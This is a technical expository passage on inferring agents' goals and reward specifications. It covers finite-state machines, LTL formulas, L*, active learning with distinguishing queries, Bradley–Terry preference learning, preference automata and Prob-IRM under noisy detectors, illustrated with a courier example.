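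A program inferred from an agent's behaviour can miss the agent's purpose. In one of Jha and colleagues' examples, the language model summarised a patrolling agent as exploring at random, with no apparent strategy. In the household simulator, requiring programs to be finite state machines lowered the best-performing model's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.44. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such goal-directed agents better.

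Assuming that an agent has a goal can also lead to wrong predictions. A courier that has walked LLRRRR every morning for a year may still set off to the left after the swap, out of habit, and an observer who assumes that it plans will wrongly predict a step to the right. Both kinds of agent appear in the ten scripts in Construction and in ordinary life, so a sensible observer would keep both explanations and look for a situation in which they imply different moves. Such a situation can take a long time to come up, which is a reason to ask questions instead, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

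## Learning formulas and machines from examples, questions and comparisons

Inverse planning needs a model of how an agent chooses its actions. A person who already knows the goal can supply more direct evidence by marking histories as good or bad, answering questions, or saying which of two histories is better. The agent that produced a history then doesn't need to have acted sensibly, and a failure can be as informative as a success.

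### How many machines fit a few examples

If we leave out the steps without a label, a courier's history is a list of the events "mail" and "office". A machine with n memory states has two transitions from each state, one for each event, and each can lead to any of the n states, so there are n²ⁿ possible transition tables. Any subset of the states may be accepting, which multiplies the number by 2ⁿ. With the start state fixed, there are 5,832 machines with three states, 1,048,576 with four and 312.5 million with five.

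Suppose someone marks "mail, office" as good, and marks "mail", "office" and the empty history as bad. No machine with one or two states fits these marks, but 108 machines with three states do. They come in pairs that differ only in the names of two states, which leaves 54 different goals. One of these goals is the errand, and in another, a second visit to the office cancels the delivery.

### Why the smallest machine is hard to find

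A machine with a separate state for every beginning of a marked history always fits the examples, but it only memorises them. Learners therefore usually look for the smallest machine that fits. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a set of marked histories is NP-complete.

We can see the difficulty by comparing the problem with graph colouring. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and we have to colour the points so that no line connects two points of the same colour. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-hard. We can turn any such graph into marked histories:

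1. Make every point and every line an event, and add one more event called "check".
2. For each line between points p and q, mark "p, line" as good and "q, line" as bad. A machine that fits must be in different memory states after p and after q, because the same next event has to give different results. Points without a line between them may share a state.
3. For each point p, mark "p, check" as good. For each line at p, mark "p, line, check" as bad. The states that follow a point must then differ from the states that follow a line.

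A five-state machine can fit these marks if and only if three colours are enough. It uses three states for the colours and two for the good and bad endings. A fast way to find the smallest machine would therefore be a fast way to colour graphs. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that it is NP-hard even to find a machine whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest size.

Finding the shortest formula that fits the examples is also hard, even if the formula may use only X and ∧. Such a formula can only require a lamp to be on at certain steps. Suppose the lamp is always on in the one good history and off at some steps in each bad history. To rule out a bad history, the formula must require the lamp to be on at one or more of the steps when the lamp was off in that history. If one of the bad histories has the lamp off only at the last step, every formula that fits needs the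 same number of Xs, so the shortest is one that requires the lamp to be on at the fewest steps. Choosing those steps is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

Nathanaël Fijalkow and Guillaume Lagarde proved in 2021 that finding short formulas is NP-complete for many fragments of LTL. They and Corto Mascle later extended the result to full LTL and almost all of its fragments.

### Practical searches

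One approach gives the problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to reward machines. Variables such as "mail leads from state 1 to state 2" describe the machine, and the formula requires the machine to give the right result for every recorded history. The solver tries one state, then two, and so on, so the first machine it finds has as few states as possible. With the courier's four marks, it fails at one and two states and succeeds at three. Modern solvers are fast on many practical problems, but Xu and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to large problems.

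State merging is faster, taking polynomial time, but it may not find the smallest machine. It starts from the machine that memorises the examples and combines states wherever this doesn't contradict the marks. For the same four histories, the starting machine has a state for each: "nothing yet", "mail", "office" and "mail, office". We can't merge "nothing yet" with "mail", because a visit to the office would then have to be both bad and good. We can merge "nothing yet" with "office", which leaves three states, with three transitions that the examples don't determine.

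In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) also give up the guarantee of finding the shortest formula. The number of formulas grows almost sevenfold with each extra symbol, so they list only "directed" formulas, which fix the order of events, and then combine these with "and" and "or".

In one example, a robot should visit an office and later a waste container, without entering a wet area. The formula F(office ∧ F X container) separates the one good history from a bad one that visits the two places in the wrong order. Two other bad histories have the right order but pass through the wet area, and G ¬wet excludes them. The algorithm joins the two formulas with "and".

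Raha and colleagues' algorithm is an anytime algorithm: it can return a usable formula early and keeps looking for shorter ones. A variant accepts a formula that gets a small share of the examples wrong, which helps when some examples are marked wrongly. Raha and colleagues report that they can build formulas about ten times as large as earlier methods could. But the algorithm searches a fragment of temporal logic without "until", which excludes rules such as ¬office U mail.

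### Learning the machine while acting

An agent can also get its examples from its own rewards. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the agent starts with a guess at the reward machine and uses it for the Q-learning with replay described earlier. If an episode's rewards contradict the guess, the agent stores that episode as a counterexample. It then infers the smallest machine consistent with all the stored episodes and continues learning.

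They prove that the agent's policy converges to an optimal one if the episodes are long enough. For an environment with s states and a true machine with u memory states, 2 to the power s + 1, times u + 1, minus 1 steps is enough. That is 255 steps for the courier's corridor. For an office grid with 108 cells, it is more than 10³³, and their experiments there used episodes of 1,000 steps. The experiments also used state merging instead of the SAT solver, which loses the guarantee. The method nevertheless learned well in all three test worlds, averaged over ten runs:

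| World | Steps until the method was optimal | Two standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Under 100,000 | Almost no reward after 2 million steps |
| Office | Under 150,000 | 60% of the best reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid | Under 400,000 | 50% of the best reward within 600,000 steps |

In the first world, a car had to stop for exactly one time step at each junction on an ordinary road and never stop on a priority road. One of the standard methods recorded which labels had occurred, but not when or how often, so it lacked the memory this task needs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for learning the right memory than for this particular way of learning it.

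### Angluin's L* algorithm

A learner that can choose its own examples avoids the hardness result. In Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, the learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular history is good. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine, and the teacher must either confirm that it is right or give a history that the machine gets wrong.

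For the courier's errand, L* proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about the empty history, "mail" and "office". All three are bad, so its first guess is a machine with one state that rejects everything.
2. The teacher replies with a counterexample, "mail, office", which is good.
3. L* asks about longer histories and finds a difference between "nothing yet" and "mail". Both are bad as they stand, but adding "office" makes only the second one good. They must therefore be different memory states.
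4. It adds the test "what if the office comes next?" to every history it is considering. The results form this table:

| History | Good now? | Good after "office"? | Memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | No | No mail |
| Mail | No | Yes | Carrying |
| Mail, office | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
| Office | No | No | No mail |
| Mail, mail | No | Yes | Carrying |
| Mail, office, mail | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
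| Mail, office, office | Yes | Yes | Delivered |

The first three rows give the memory states, and the last four give the remaining transitions. For example, "mail, mail" has the same answers as "mail", so a second visit to the mail changes nothing. The resulting machine is the courier's, and the teacher accepts it. L* has used ten membership queries and two equivalence queries. Including the counterexample, the teacher has marked eleven histories. Only one goal with a three-state machine fits all eleven, whereas 54 fit the earlier four marks. State merging also finds the right machine from these eleven histories.

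L* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest correct machine has states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the number of states, the number of event symbols and the length of the longest counterexample.

A person could answer the membership queries, although some are about odd histories, such as one with three visits to the office in a row. Equivalence queries are much harder. Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what a complete specification permits. A teacher for L* also has to construct a counterexample.

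### Questions about single histories

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* presents a method in which the teacher only marks single histories and can give hints. The learner lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that fits the marks so far. It takes a short one as its hypothesis, compares it with a rival, and looks for a history that satisfies only one of them. The teacher's mark on that history eliminates at least one of the two. If no such history exists, the formulas mean the same thing, and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

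Suppose four formulas fit a courier's successful walk: F mail, F office, F mail ∧ F office, and F(mail ∧ F office). Three questions settle the matter:

- Is "mail" alone good? No, which eliminates F mail.
- Is "office" alone good? No, which eliminates F office.
- Is "office, mail" good? No, which eliminates F mail ∧ F office.

The learner is certain to find the right goal if its list includes a correct formula and it compares every rival. It provably needs at most as many questions as there are different goals on the list, minus one, which could be millions. In the experiments, it needed far fewer. It found all 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary histories and 16 in simulated environments, in each of five runs. On average, it needed 16.2 marked histories in the first group and 12.5 in the second, including the ten it started with. The longest targets needed up to 32 marked histories, with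 as many as 5.1 million candidates.

Computing time and memory limited the method. For targets with seven symbols, a run took about eight seconds when the list included formulas of up to eight symbols. With a limit of nine, one run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A version that used a SAT solver needed 0.6 gigabytes, but only two of its eight runs finished within ten minutes. The learner also received the target's size to within one symbol, which a real user wouldn't know.

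Comparing all the rivals was important. When the learner stopped once three rivals in a row had yielded no question, it found the target in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs with arbitrary histories and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in the environments, depending on the order of comparison.

Testing the learned formula on random histories is a common substitute for an equivalence query. If the formula agrees with the teacher on 60 random histories, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 5% of histories of that kind. In the environments, 60 random tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The remaining formulas were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random histories, but a purposeful agent might encounter those histories all the time.

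The optional hints come from questions such as "Is something required missing?" A teacher might answer that a delivery must follow every pickup. When the learner used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer questions. Incorrect hints used the same way lowered its success rate to between 54% and 74%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the learner used hints only to change the order of the comparisons.

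The teacher in all these tests was a program that never marked a history wrongly. A single wrong mark from a person would permanently remove the intended formula from the list.

### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two histories is better than to mark each one. The standard way to use such comparisons is to fit a linear reward, a weighted sum of features of the history. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers history A to history B is

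P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d)),

where w is the list of weights and d is the difference between the two histories' features. For example, if A has one more unit of a single feature and people prefer it nine times out of ten, the best weight is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Misfit is measured by the negative logarithm of the probability of all the observed answers. This is a convex function of the weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Fitting the weights is therefore far easier than searching for a machine. With neural networks that predict rewards, the function is no longer convex.

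But convexity only helps if the features include what the preferences depend on. The walks LLRRRRLL and RRLLLLRR make the same moves from the same cells in a different order, and only the first completes the errand. Without discounting, every reward on cells and moves gives them the same total. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance of preferring either, whatever the weights and however many comparisons people make. A feature for "office after mail" would solve this, but adding it means supplying the memory by hand. If we know the machine, fitting weights to pairs of cell and memory state is still convex, so the hard part is choosing the machine.

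In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) also learn the memory. Their algorithm searches for a preference automaton, the machine with partially ordered memory states described earlier. A user can say that one history is better than another, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the last answer because it ranks all histories by a single reward.

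Finding the smallest preference automaton that fits a set of comparisons is at least as hard as finding the smallest ordinary automaton that fits a set of histories marked good or bad. Given the marked histories, we can declare all the good ones equal, all the bad ones equal, and every good one better than every bad one. Any preference automaton that fits these comparisons gives an ordinary automaton of the same size that fits the marks. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete.

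Their practical method first groups histories that the answers link as equally good, then uses the other comparisons to order the groups. It then applies state merging, rejecting any merger that would put histories from different groups in the same memory state. If the comparisons cover every transition, distinguish every pair of states and determine the whole order, the method provably finds the right automaton in polynomial time.

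They tested this on the preferences for the flower-pollinating robot bee, using random histories and computer-generated comparisons. The table shows how many of ten samples gave the right automaton:

| Histories in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
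| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Computing time averaged at most about 40 seconds. The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle. Comparing each of 200 histories with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons, far more than a person would make to convey a preference that can be stated in four lines. A learner that chose its comparisons could probably manage with fewer, as the learner that chooses its histories does.

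The method also has no protection against mistaken answers. One wrong answer of "equally good" merges two whole groups, whereas one wrong answer among many only slightly shifts the weights of a linear reward. If the answers never connect two groups, the method treats them as incomparable, so its result is the same whether a user refused to rank two outcomes or was never asked.

### When the event labels are wrong

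The methods described so far assume that events are detected without error. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* introduces Prob-IRM, a method that learns reward machines from unreliable detectors.

Even a good detector can leave a lot of doubt. In one of the paper's examples, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not a cell has coffee. But only 2 of the 108 cells in the office have coffee. If the agent visited every cell once, it could expect 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones, so the probability that there is coffee when the alarm goes off is only 65%.

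Prob-IRM handles this doubt in four steps:

1. It turns each recorded history into several possible versions by drawing every event at random with its estimated probability.
2. It gives each version a penalty that grows with the number of times it was drawn. A logic-based learning program then looks for a machine that keeps the sum of its own length and the penalties for unexplained versions as small as possible. Unlikely versions have low penalties, so the program can ignore them instead of adding states to explain a detector's error.
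3. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each memory state. After one coffee alarm, it is about 65% sure that it has coffee and 35% sure that it doesn't. It chooses actions based on these probabilities, and its reward for a step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure.
4. When an episode ends, the agent compares these probabilities with what actually happened. If they have been too far off on average, it learns a new machine.

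Old successes could get lost in the second step, because an agent that always takes the same good route stops producing examples of other routes. Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from its current machine. In tests at several noise levels, it did about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than recurrent neural networks, which have to learn their own form of memory.

The method still assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is supervising. It also assumes that a detector's alarms are equally reliable everywhere, but the envelope poster in cell 4 sets off the courier's mail detector. With the coffee detector's figures, a courier that passed the poster three times would be 96% sure that it had the mail, because it would count every alarm as new evidence. The supervisor could tell it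 that the delivery had failed, but learning a new machine wouldn't correct the detector.
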